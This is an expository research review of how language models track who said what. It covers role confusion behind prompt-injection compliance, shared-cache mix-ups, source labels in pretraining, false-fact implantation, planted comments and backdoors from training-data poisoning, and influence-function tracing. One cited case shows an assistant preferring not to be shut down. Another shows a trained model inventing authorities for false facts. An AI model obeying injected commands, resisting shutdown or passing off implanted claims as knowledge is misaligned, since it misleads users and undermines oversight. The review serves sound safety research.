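He still sees two hints that the probe's directions aren't the cause. The first is that about 95% of the difference in activations between the two versions of the text lies outside those directions. This is fairly weak evidence, because the probe covers only a few of the thousands of dimensions in the activations, and a small part of the difference could have a large effect. The second is that among texts of the same style, the probe's reading no longer predicted compliance. This is more of a problem for the original account, at least for text that imitates reasoning.

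One of the paper's authors replied under Mogford's post and agreed that the probe's directions are measurements, not the cause of the behaviour. The team had seen promising results from changing activations, but these weren't robust. The author claims that role confusion causes compliance, whether or not the probe has found the exact direction responsible. The argument relies on a method from economics. When economists can't control a cause directly, they vary something else that affects it and measure the outcome.

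In the 1,000 trials, the other factor was the text around the command. The researchers measured the reading before compliance, so compliance can't have caused it. A hidden third factor would have to change with real role tags when the words stay the same, respond to false statements about who is speaking, and influence compliance. The author argues that anything meeting these conditions is the role or part of it. The author accepts that the trials with reworded reasoning are harder to interpret, because rewording changes many things at once.

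The argument works only if the surrounding text affects compliance solely through the role the model represents, but the model could also accept a false claim in that text. Suppose a letter from a stranger says that your manager wants a file sent. You might believe the claim and send the file while knowing that the letter came from the stranger. Likewise, a model could correctly represent a web page as tool output and still accept a statement on the page that the user wrote the command.

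A high user reading from the probe isn't always a mistake, because a message's speaker can differ from its role. Users wrote the messages that Ye and colleagues placed inside tool tags, so if the probe detects the apparent speaker, its reading of those messages was correct, even though their role was tool output. But the apparent speaker shouldn't determine whether the model obeys.

A later experiment with injected commands further supports the causal claim. Without changing the text, the researchers shifted a command's activations towards those of the same command with a user label, and compliance rose steeply. Shifting them towards a tool label lowered it. The change in activations must therefore have caused the change in behaviour. But the direction of the shift came from comparing two labels, so it contains everything those labels change, which may include signs that the user approved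 the command.

There is strong evidence that style can outweigh tags, and that some internal difference between user-labelled and tool-labelled commands affects compliance. It is less clear that models lack a usable representation of the true role. Ye and colleagues say that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the activations, which is a stronger claim than that their probes failed to find it. They acknowledge that they probed only four models, with between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and that a linear probe assumes a model represents each role as a direction. Defences that mark roles more strongly would be easier to build if models already represented the true role.

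### When linked models confuse their own assignments

Models can also confuse their own instructions with those of another model when they share activations instead of text. As a model processes a prompt, each layer stores two lists of numbers for every token, called the key and the value. Attention uses the key to find the token and the value to pass on what the token contains. The stored keys and values form the key-value cache. Some systems let one model read another's cache directly, which can save it from reading the other's text.

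In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) linked two copies of the same model in this way. Each copy had a private card about choosing a delivery service. One card might give fastest delivery as the priority, and the other highest reliability. Only the partner's card mentioned a surcharge on Thursdays. The receiver read its own card, gained access to the partner's cache, and then answered questions about both cards.

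Each part of the receiver's attention combined what it would have retrieved from its own cache, $o_{\text{own}}$, with what it would have retrieved from the partner's, $o_{\text{par}}$:

$$o = (1-\beta)\,o_{\text{own}} + \beta\,o_{\text{par}}$$

The share $\beta$ depends on how well the keys in each cache match the receiver's queries. In the main experiment, attention scored the partner's tokens in the same way as the receiver's own, and both sets of tokens had the same position numbers.

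The receiver gave the correct surcharge every time, so it did receive the partner's information. But when asked which priority it had been assigned at the start, it gave the partner's priority about half the time. The table compares this with other ways of passing on the information.

| What the receiver gets from its partner | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Cache, at the same positions | 49.3% | 49.1% |
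| Cache, placed in front | 5.0% | 43.4% |
| Text message without a name | 14.6% | 0% |
| Text message with a name | 0% | 0% |

If the receiver ignored whose priority was whose, we would expect it to claim the wrong one in half of its answers. The partner's card already named the partner. Rewriting the card in the third person to make this clearer hardly helped Qwen, which still claimed the wrong priority in 47.8% of answers.

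Placing the cache in front of the receiver's own text almost solved the problem for Qwen, but it didn't help either model attribute priorities correctly. When Xu asked which priority the partner had, Qwen's correct answers fell from 17.3% to 12.8% after the move, and Llama's from 41.0% to 31.5%. The models had become less likely to give the partner's priority as an answer to any question. One kind of attribution error can therefore become rarer even when a model still fails to keep track of who said what.

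The receiver also couldn't reliably report the mix-up. When the partner's cache counted double, Qwen reported in 96.1% of answers that somebody else's memory had been inserted, but it also reported this in 93.9% of answers when the inserted cache was a copy of its own.

In a comment thread, moss_42's comment comes after Reyes's article, so the model processes it with the article in context and has a chance to detect the change of speaker. In the linked system, however, the partner's cache was computed without the receiver's card, and at the same positions there is no point in the text where one speaker stops and the other starts. The linked system's errors on half of the answers are therefore weak evidence of how often models confuse commenters.

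The text messages are closer to a thread, and putting a name on them helped. When a message had a name, the receiver never described the partner's priority as its own and usually attributed it correctly. When there was no name, the receiver rarely reported having been assigned that priority, but it reported now using it in 43% of Qwen's answers and 42% of Llama's. Both models could usually recall their own assignment, yet they sometimes reported following advice from an unnamed message. Xu tested only two small models on one family of artificial tasks, so these figures may not apply to web pages.

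## Whether training stores a claim together with its source

Training on the gardening page slightly changes the model's weights, but the model does not keep the page itself. Suppose a user later asks whether spraying helps against blight. If the model has retained something like "moss_42 says that spraying stops blight", it can leave the claim out or present it as one commenter's opinion. If it has retained only "spraying stops blight", it may pass the claim on as advice.

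A low penalty on the page doesn't show which of these the model has learned. Suppose two models each give "stops" a probability of 0.9 after moss_42's name and "Spraying leaves at noon", and "spreads" a probability of 0.9 after Reyes's name and "Spraying". The penalty for either word is $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.1$ in both models. But if we ask about spraying without showing them the page, one might answer "spreads" nine times out of ten and the other "stops" just as often. The question never appears on the page without a name attached, so training on the page doesn't favour either answer. In the formula for mixing speakers, the model learns from the page what each speaker would write, $P(w \mid s)$, but its answer also depends on $b(s)$, the probability it gives each speaker after a user's question.

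The model uses the same weights to make the prediction with and without moss_42's name, so it can't keep the two cases completely separate. An adjustment that makes "stops" more likely after the name will probably make it slightly more likely elsewhere too.

### Source labels on whole pages

A direct way to keep a source with its text is to write it at the top of every page. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) does this with web domains such as en.wikipedia.org. Its method, MeCo, adds the domain to each page for the first 90% of training and leaves it out for the last 10%, so that the model also learns to work without it. The training loss covers only the page's text, so the model can use the domain to predict the page but is not trained to predict the domain.

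A MeCo model with 1.6 billion parameters reached an average of 56.7% on ten benchmarks after 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model scored 55.7% after the same amount of training and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. The final stage of training without domain labels was essential, since a model trained with a label on every page until the end averaged only 50.3% when the researchers tested it without labels.

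The labels also gave the researchers some control over the model's answers. On a set of commonsense questions, the MeCo model got 54.7% right with no address in the prompt, 60.9% after the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6% after that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Addresses that the researchers invented to suit each benchmark raised the MeCo model's average by 0.5 points and the ordinary model's by only 0.1. So the MeCo model had learned to answer differently for different sources, but these results don't show that it remembered which site made which claim. An address like Fact Monster's may simply lead the model to write like a quiz site, where the answers are usually right.

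Replacing every domain with a random string worked just as well. The benefit apparently came from marking which pages shared a site, not from the meaning of names like "wikipedia". This is encouraging for usernames, since "moss_42" doesn't mean anything either. But a domain labels a whole page, so Reyes, moss_42 and the spammer would all have the gardening site's label.

Other researchers have had mixed results with such labels. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters and put full web addresses on 90% of the training text. With five worked examples in each test prompt, the model with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. After 100 billion tokens it averaged 47.8% on the tests, against 46.7% for the ordinary model. Without the examples, the two scored almost the same, at 46.9% and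 46.7%. Labels for a page's educational quality, or for its topic and format, didn't help. They also trained a MeCo model, which did no better than the ordinary one, and suggest that different data, models and testing software may explain this. All these differences are around one percentage point, and Gao and colleagues trained each of their models only once, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

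*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, found that the quality and topic labels had been too coarse. A model trained with quality scores in tenths instead of whole numbers also needed only 60 billion tokens to match 100 billion of ordinary training. With topic labels that a language model wrote freely instead of choosing from a fixed list, it took 80 billion. The researchers also tried putting labels after the text, so the model had to predict them, and the best of these versions needed 80 billion.

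To test whether the labels affected what the models represented about authors, they also trained probes to identify which of 13 journalists had written an article in *The Guardian*. In a middle layer, the probes were most accurate for models trained with web addresses or detailed topic labels, and least accurate for the ordinary model. Labelling pages may therefore help a model distinguish writers even when no label names one. However, the models were given the articles, so the test measures how well they recognise an author while reading, not whether they remember who made a claim.

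Source labels can also make a model worse at inferring the information the labels provide. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) showed this with artificial text whose hidden properties the researchers controlled. Each sequence's grammar depended on five choices between two sets of rules, giving $2^5 = 32$ possible grammars. The researchers put labels for one, three or all five choices in front of half the training sequences. They then gave each model the start of a new sequence without labels and counted how often it continued grammatically.

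| Choices labelled in training | 5 tokens given | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Given only five tokens, the models trained with three or five labels almost always failed. Probes for the hidden choices did no better than chance on these two models, although they worked on the model trained without labels. With 50 or 100 tokens, most of this difference disappeared. The average penalty on unlabelled text was about the same for all four models, so it did not reveal the problem.

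This fits the earlier finding that web addresses helped only with longer prompts. Many comments are as short as "No need", and a model trained on threads that always include usernames might be worse at inferring who wrote such a comment when the username is missing. This is a guess based on experiments with artificial grammars, and nobody in these studies labelled individual comments.

### Learning to trust some sources more than others

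A model that can tell its sources apart might also learn which ones are usually right. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested this with invented aliases for famous people. A typical training statement was "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", meaning that "xyz" is another name for Cleopatra. The first word, "qwerty", is a tag, a random string that stands for a source. The researchers used two tags.

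They trained the model, Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages. The first stage contained statements with either the reliable or the unreliable tag, along with questions and answers about the aliases, such as "What did xyz do?" and "Queen". The answers always agreed with statements that had the reliable tag and contradicted those with the unreliable one. For example, if the unreliable tag introduced the statement that "abc" was Socrates, an answer might be that abc had lived in the UK. The second stage contained only statements, all about new aliases, and the tags were the only evidence of which ones were right.

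The model later answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when the statements about them had the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the difference "small but significant". It was larger when they asked the model directly whose alias it was. They found a similar effect in other language models and in an image model. Among the Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with model size.

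The training penalty was almost the same for statements with either tag, which means the model predicted both sources' statements about equally well. But it relied more on one source when it answered questions. This experiment shows the same problem as the example of the two imaginary models.

In another version, where each tag was right for only 95% of the people, the model even absorbed false statements with the reliable tag more than true statements with the unreliable one. If the same happened on the gardening site, a model that had learned to trust Reyes might absorb one of her rare mistakes more readily than a correct comment by moss_42.

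The researchers trained linear probes on the model's activations while it answered questions about an alias, to find out which tag had introduced the alias. With the usual word order (tag, alias, person), the probes failed, and couldn't even detect whether the model had seen a statement about the alias. They succeeded when the alias came before the tag. This fits next-token prediction, since only the second order trains the model to predict the tag from the alias. On web pages, the username usually comes before the comment, as the tag does in the first order. So a model might learn less from moss_42 than from Reyes and still have no usable record of which of them made which claim. A failed linear probe is only modest evidence for this, since the model could store the source in a form that such a probe can't detect.

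Krasheninnikov and colleagues discuss three possible explanations for the effect. One concerns gradients, the lists of numbers that show how the penalty would change with each of the model's weights. Training moves the weights a small step $\eta$ against the gradient. If $g_{\text{claim}}$ is the gradient for a statement and $g_{\text{question}}$ the gradient for a question about it, training on the statement changes the penalty on the answer by roughly

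$$-\eta\, g_{\text{claim}} \cdot g_{\text{question}}$$

When the gradients for a statement and its matching question point in similar directions, learning to predict the statement also improves the answer. After the first stage, the researchers measured these gradients for statements that the model had not yet trained on, and found that they were better aligned when the statement had the reliable tag. It is less clear why training produces this alignment. Theory suggests that training on small batches of text encourages it. The effect did weaken with larger batches, but so did the model's performance on everything else.

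A second explanation is that the model stores statements in different places depending on their tag, and learns to retrieve only from where the reliable ones are stored. The failed probes make it unlikely that the model checks the tag when it answers, but it may still have learned which place to retrieve from. A third explanation is that the tags come to mean something like "this is true" and "this is false". The researchers find this interpretation useful but say they couldn't have used it to predict the result, because no training question rewarded the model for applying those meanings to new aliases.

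One result fits none of these explanations well. When the second stage also included statements with a new tag, the model identified the aliases in them more accurately than the aliases in statements with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this, but the model may have learned mainly to discount the unreliable source. In a version that combined both stages, the model absorbed more from statements with the reliable tag.

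Web pages also provide much weaker evidence about reliability than this experiment did. In the experiment, every statement had its tag right next to it, and the model saw many answers that confirmed or contradicted each source. Most commenters on web pages write only a few comments, and other pages seldom show whether those comments were right. A model is more likely to learn how reliable a large website is than how reliable moss_42 is.

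### Training a model to name its sources

Researchers can also train a model to name its sources. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes a method that gives every training document an identifier. During pretraining, the model learns to link each document's content to its identifier. It then trains on example questions whose answers include the identifier of the supporting document. These examples cover only some of the documents, and the researchers test the model on the rest. To name the right source in the test, the model must use a link it learned in pretraining.

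The order of the text matters here too. Gao and colleagues point out that this method puts the identifier after the document, whereas MeCo puts the web domain before it. Predicting the identifier after the document trains a model to go from a claim to its source. Ordinary comment threads train it to go from source to claim, which may produce the one-way recall that Lampinen and colleagues found with invented celebrities.

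If the whole gardening page has one identifier, the model could correctly cite the page for the claim that spraying stops blight, but the user wouldn't know that a commenter made the claim or that the article's author had rejected it. Developers could give each comment its own identifier, but they would have to do it before extraction removes the boundaries between comments and article.

### Facts that come loose from their documents

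Slocum and colleagues tested whether a source's apparent credibility affects how well false facts can be implanted in a model, such as the claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F. Their synthetic documents attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular. The source made almost no difference to how strongly the model treated the claims as true. Documents rewritten in everyday rather than technical language implanted the claims less strongly on some tests, but they were also more generic, so the cause is unclear.

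This doesn't contradict the experiment with tags, because there the model had plenty of evidence that one source was wrong, while in Slocum and colleagues' documents every source agreed. Pretraining may have taught the model that a famous institution is more reliable than an unknown person, but any such lesson had little effect when thousands of documents supported the same claim.

A disclaimer is a stronger warning than an obscure source, because it states that the claim is false. Slocum and colleagues found that disclaimers in the documents weakened the models' belief in only the most implausible claims, although the models recognised the disclaimers when asked. The models had evidently learned both the claims and the warnings, but the warnings usually didn't stop them from using the claims. This is probably the most direct evidence that training can separate a claim from text that qualifies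 it. On the gardening page, Reyes's "Spraying spreads blight" is a sort of disclaimer for moss_42's comment. It may protect a model even less, because it contradicts the comment without mentioning it.

Another part of the method shows that a label can affect when a model mentions a claim without affecting whether the model treats it as true. Early versions of the models often mentioned the implanted fact in unrelated conversations. To prevent this, the researchers put the same short marker in front of every synthetic document, did not penalize the models for failing to predict the marker, and mixed in ordinary web pages. The models then mentioned the fact much less often there, but they still treated it as true when it was relevant, even though the marker was absent from the prompt. If usernames worked like this marker, a model might rarely mention moss_42's claim unprompted and yet use it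 whenever someone asked about blight.

Slocum and colleagues also looked in the activations for signs of where the facts came from. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a model with 8 billion parameters, trained a probe to separate true from false statements, and tested it on subjects it had not seen. The probe detected most of the implanted false facts but missed the most plausible ones, which concerned recent events. For those, the researchers found no linear difference from genuine knowledge. Even where the probe succeeded, the model didn't necessarily disbelieve the claim. The probe may have responded to other features of the synthetic documents, which used words of surprise more often than ordinary web text.

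A model may name the source of a claim when the source is in its prompt, but lose this habit through training. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B. The original model sometimes accepted these facts but nearly always said they came from the prompt. On simple questions, only 9% of its answers used the false fact without naming the prompt as the source.

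The researchers then trained the model on documents written as if various false facts were true, each preceded by a special tag containing its fact. They also included true facts and ordinary instructions so that the model would otherwise behave normally. Afterwards, they tested it with new false facts in the same tag. After training on 100 facts, 65% of the model's answers used the new fact without mentioning the prompt, and this rose to 86% after training on 10,000. The model also made up authorities to support the false facts, and in one case dismissed the true account as outdated.

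Here the source was still in the prompt, so the model could have named it, but it had learned from the documents to state such facts as its own knowledge. The researchers intended this because they wanted to make models believe false things during safety tests. Ordinary web text may have a similar effect by accident, because most of it makes claims without giving their sources. The model still tended, however, to credit the prompt for events after its knowledge cutoff, which it couldn't have known about otherwise. It also gave up its claims more easily when challenged than models trained on many documents about a single fact.

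### Planted comments

False claims in comments can be deliberate. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment that somebody plants on a web page would end up in a model's training data. They multiplied the share of crawled pages with comments, the share of planted comments that survive text extraction, and the share of those whose pages pass the later filters:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

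About 0.13% of crawled pages would carry a planted comment into the training data. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, the data set whose filters the researchers used.

The estimate assumes that someone could plant a comment on every page where Graf and colleagues detected a comment system. By their count, only about 23% of those pages accept comments from people without an account, and including only these would lower the estimate to about 0.03%. Moderators would presumably delete some comments too. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overestimated how many pages someone could plant comments on and that other developers' filters could give different results.

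Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose, which can remove the signs that a claim came from a comment. When the researchers had a model rephrase pages in the style of Wikipedia, 65% of the planted claims survived, but only 34% of the pages still had the question-and-answer format. In the other surviving cases, the claim was simply part of the text, so a model trained on those pages would be trained on a commenter's opinion written as if it were encyclopedia text.

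To measure the effect on models, the researchers wrote short texts that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. Each text contained a question and an answer. One format used the labels "User" and "Assistant", as in a chat transcript, another used "Q" and "A", and the third had no labels. The team trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included the planted texts, then post-trained them on ordinary instructions and conversations that contained no planted texts.

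On held-out questions, models trained without planted text assigned a higher probability to the answer that favoured the planted side 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points higher this figure was for models whose training data was 0.1% planted text.

| Parameters | Transcript, before post-training | Q&A, before | No labels, before | Transcript, after post-training | Q&A, after | No labels, after |
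|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +18.2 | +17.7 | +7.4 | +8.1 | +9.0 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +19.2 | +19.4 | +5.6 | +4.6 | +7.7 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +19.5 | +19.6 | +4.9 | +4.2 | +2.0 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +17.9 | +17.4 | +0.9 | +2.8 | +0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +19.3 | +18.2 | +2.6 | +2.2 | −0.3 |

Before post-training, the format made almost no difference, so planted text doesn't need to look like a conversation to influence a base model. But the researchers tested each base model in the format it was trained on. They would have had to train a model on transcripts and test it on questions without labels to find out whether it stored the claim separately from the format.

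Post-training removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At 1.3 billion parameters, the unlabelled texts no longer had a measurable effect, while the labelled ones still shifted preferences by two or three points. This difference is too small to rely on, because the test had only 60 questions, 20 for each of the three pairs of rivals, and a single question accounts for 1.7 points. After post-training, the researchers also put all the questions in a chat format, which is more like the transcripts than the unlabelled texts are. A model that no longer shows a preference in chat may still have it in other settings.

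Smaller amounts of planted text also worked on base models. With transcripts making up only 0.001% of the training data, the preference rose by 11.2 points in the largest model and by 3.0 in the smallest. It would be easy to conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, but they also trained on more text, so the same percentage meant more copies. Each set had 40 planted texts. If they averaged about 50 tokens, the largest model, which trained on some 52 billion tokens, saw each one about 260 times:

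$$\frac{52{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00001}{40 \times 50} = 260$$

The smallest model saw each text only about 13 times. For comparison, moss_42 made the claim about spraying once.

Graf and colleagues cite earlier work by Souly and colleagues, who found that about 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears in response to a trigger, regardless of the size of the model or its training data. Zhang and colleagues found that the effects of planted text can persist through later training. Carlini and colleagues showed that attackers could get text into training data through well-known sources such as Wikipedia. A backdoor may need fewer documents than a false claim because an unusual trigger rarely appears in other training text, while a false claim about tomato blight has to outweigh everything else in the training data about tomatoes.

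It matters a lot for the gardening page whether the planted texts were inside other pages during training. Graf and colleagues inserted comments into real pages to estimate how many would survive the software. For the training experiments, they describe mixing in the questions and answers as a share of all tokens, but don't mention any surrounding page. The experiments therefore show that models absorb short, repeated claims, but they don't show what happens when a claim appears below someone else's article.

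The surrounding page could strengthen or weaken the effect. A model might treat comments below a reliable article as more credible, especially if it doesn't detect the change of speaker. Or it might identify them as comments and rely on them less, particularly if the article contradicts them. Researchers could test this by training models on the same comment alone, under an article that agrees with it, and under one that disagrees. They could include the username in half of the cases, then ask the models, without the page, what spraying does to blight and who says so.

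## Tracing a model's behaviour to passages in its training data

Researchers who plant claims in training text know where a model's answer probably came from, but usually the source is unknown. Training-data attribution estimates which training examples caused a finished model to do something, such as advise a user to water tomatoes at the base. If researchers could divide that estimate among the different writers on a page, they could check whether the model learned its advice from Reyes's article or from the comments below it.

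### Searching for matching text

The easiest method is to search the training data for the model's own words. The tool OLMoTrace does this for models whose training data is public. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it matched a passage about a little princess and her pet fox, from a story in Chinese, to the pretraining corpus. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a tool that compares meaning instead of wording. It converts the user's prompt into a list of numbers and retrieves the documents in Dolma whose lists are most similar.

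Either tool might find the gardening page, but that wouldn't show that the page affected the model. If a thousand pages recommend watering at the base, the model might have given the same advice without any one of them. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes finding sources that support an output from finding the data that shaped the model's behaviour.

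### The influence score

The direct way to measure a page's effect is to delete it, train the model again and compare the two models. This takes one training run per page. Influence functions, a method from statistics that Koh and Liang brought to modern neural networks in 2017, estimate this effect without retraining.

Suppose training finds the weights $\theta$ that give the lowest average penalty, or loss, over $N$ documents. Now give one document $z$ a little extra weight, $\epsilon$. The new weights minimise

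$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} L(z_j,\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta)$$

At a minimum, the gradient is zero. As $\epsilon$ grows, the weights have to shift to keep it at zero. Differentiating that condition at $\epsilon = 0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\theta) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

To get from the weights to a behaviour, we need to express the behaviour as a number $f(\theta)$. This could be the log-probability of the answer "Water at the base" when a user asks how to water tomatoes. By the chain rule, the document's influence on it is

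$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta)$$

The last factor is the gradient of the training loss on the document. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights against this gradient. The middle factor is the inverse of the Hessian. The Hessian, $H$, is a table of numbers that describes how sharply the average loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse keeps the shift small for weights whose change would badly hurt predictions on the rest of the training data, and allows a larger shift for weights that hardly affect those predictions. The first factor, the gradient of the behaviour, measures how much these shifts change the answer.

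For example, a model might have a single parameter. Raising it lowers the loss on the page (gradient −1) and makes the answer more likely (gradient 2), and the curvature is 4. The influence is then $-2 \times \frac{1}{4} \times (-1) = 0.5$. A positive score means that extra weight on the page makes the answer more likely. Some papers use the opposite convention. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) takes the loss on a test example as the behaviour, so a positive score means that extra weight on the training example raises that loss.

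Removing the document amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/N$, so the predicted change in the behaviour is $-\mathcal{I}_f(z)/N$. The Hessian is hard to compute because it would have $10^{18}$ entries for a model with a billion weights, so researchers approximate it. A common approximation, EK-FAC, treats the network's layers as independent. The crudest one ignores curvature, which leaves only the product of two gradients that Krasheninnikov and colleagues used to study reliable and unreliable tags.

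### Splitting a page's score by speaker

The loss on a document is the sum of the losses on its tokens, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The document's score therefore splits into one part for each token, and we can add these parts up for any span $s$:

$$\mathcal{I}_s = \nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \sum_{t \in s} \nabla \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}), \qquad \mathcal{I}_f(z) = \sum_s \mathcal{I}_s$$

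(The minus sign has gone because each token's loss is minus its log-probability.) Here are invented scores for the gardening page, where the behaviour is answering "Water at the base":

| Span | Speaker | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Article | Dana Reyes | +0.8 |
| Comment | moss_42 | −0.7 |
| Reply | Dana Reyes | +0.2 |
| Last comment | Spammer | +0.1 |
| Whole page | | +0.4 |

The comment and the reply together score −0.5, so the total is 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4. Splitting the score by author shows that Reyes's own words strongly support her advice, at +1.0 over her two spans, and that moss_42's words count against it. From the total alone, the page seems to support the advice only mildly.

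But the score of −0.7 depends on the text before moss_42's comment as well as the comment itself. The model predicts each token from everything before it on the page, so training on "stops" adjusts what the model predicts after Reyes's article, moss_42's name (if it's still in the text) and "Spraying leaves at noon". Under a different article, the same comment would produce a different gradient and a different score. If the earlier text already made "stops" almost certain, the gradient for that word would be close to zero.

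For the same reason, we can't work out exactly what deleting a span would do by subtracting its score. Without the comment and the reply, the spam would come straight after the article, and its score might drop from 0.1 to 0.05. The shortened page would score 0.85, not the 0.9 we get by subtraction. The error could be much larger in a thread where later comments answer the deleted one.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) mostly uses a simpler split, by the position at which the network does its computation. This split is less suitable for speakers. The part for one position also reflects the prediction of later tokens, so some of moss_42's effect would count as Reyes's. The split also credits the token before the one being predicted. When a model learns to predict "George", the credit goes to the preceding word, "President".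 At a change of speaker, the last token of one person's span would therefore get credit for the next person's first word.

They also tried scoring each token in two ways, as a token to predict and as context. In a passage that influenced the answer to "Water is composed of", "hydrogen" scored highest as a predicted token and "water" scored highest as context. The context score could be useful for studying usernames, because it estimates how much a name contributes to what the model learns from the comment after it.

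### What researchers have traced

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. One of their test cases was an exchange in which an assistant, asked to consent to being shut down, replied that it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential pretraining passages only shared phrases with this exchange, and one was about Anglican bishops. For the largest model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a crew prepares to leave its ship's computer, Hal. The reply came from a fine-tuned assistant, but the researchers computed the influence scores on pretrained models and could search only part of the training data.

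The scene with Hal has several speakers, so it could have been used to test whether the influence came from Hal's lines or the crew's. Grosse and colleagues highlighted influential tokens but didn't total the influence for each character. They found that influence fell to nearly zero when two key phrases appeared in the opposite order, which fits the one-way recall that Lampinen and colleagues found in fine-tuned models.

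In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) scored 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. The answers to mathematical reasoning questions almost never appeared there. The influential documents for those questions showed how to solve similar problems, and a document that helped with one question tended to help with others of the same type. Each document was a block of 512 tokens, long enough to contain the whole gardening page.

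*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) used a method called TrackStar to trace facts in a model with 8 billion parameters to passages in 160 billion tokens of C4. TrackStar did worse than BM25, a standard keyword search, at finding passages that state the fact. Its scores may still be right, since a passage can help a model answer a question without containing the answer.

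*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to whole post-training data sets. The researchers found directions in the models' activations that control sycophancy and measured how strongly each data set activated them. For all three models, the four data sets with the strongest effect on these directions consisted of example instructions and responses rather than comparisons of better and worse answers.

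No published study appears to have divided a document's influence among the people who wrote it, but several have examined parts of documents. The closest is *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025), which traced toxic language in a small model to its web training data. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores and retraining reduced toxicity by at most 10%. The researchers then scored individual tokens, chose at most 2% of them, and penalised the model for predicting those, which made models up to ten times less toxic. On a page with one abusive comment, this method could suppress the comment and leave the article alone, but it wouldn't identify who wrote either.

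Other papers group or highlight tokens in ways that could be adapted. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) adds up influence by the structural role of tokens, such as the end of a word. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) highlights tokens that contribute to a style, including first-person narration. *Tokengeist* (2026) separates the contributions of system, user, assistant and tool, but only within a conversation the model is reading.

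In Dolma, each Reddit comment is a separate document, so an ordinary document score already covers a single speaker, though it can't measure the effect of the surrounding thread.

### Why a short comment can disappear

A single attribution score for a long page can hide the influence of one comment. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the fixed output of a made-up function, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. The evidence for a fact was usually in a few tokens, and averaging over the whole document obscured it.

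The ordinary loss made this worse. If the model gives a token probability $p$, then

$$\nabla L_{\text{ordinary}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}, \qquad L_{\text{log-odds}} = -\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Once the model gives "stops" a probability of 0.99 in moss_42's comment, the ordinary gradient is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. The comment's score can therefore be tiny because the model has learned the comment well.

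In one test with 50 documents per fact and many misleading documents, a simple gradient method recovered 1% of the right documents. Keeping only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised this to 30%, using log-odds alone raised it to 35%, and combining the two raised it to 100%. When a page's influence is split by speaker, scores based on log-odds or on a few top tokens may locate the influential comment better, but they no longer add up to the page's influence under the training loss.

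### Could Concept Influence target a speaker?

An influence score normally concerns one particular answer, which can make the method favour documents with similar wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the answer with a direction in the model's activations. If $v$ is the direction and $a(x)$ the activations for a test text $x$, the behaviour becomes

$$f(\theta) = v \cdot a(x)$$

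The rest of the calculation is much the same. The researchers fine-tuned models on data sets that were half harmless and half bad, such as bad medical advice or insecure code, and used directions for "evil" and sycophancy. They removed the examples with the highest scores, retrained the models, and had a language model rate the result. For "evil" in Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence beat the other attribution methods on all four data sets.

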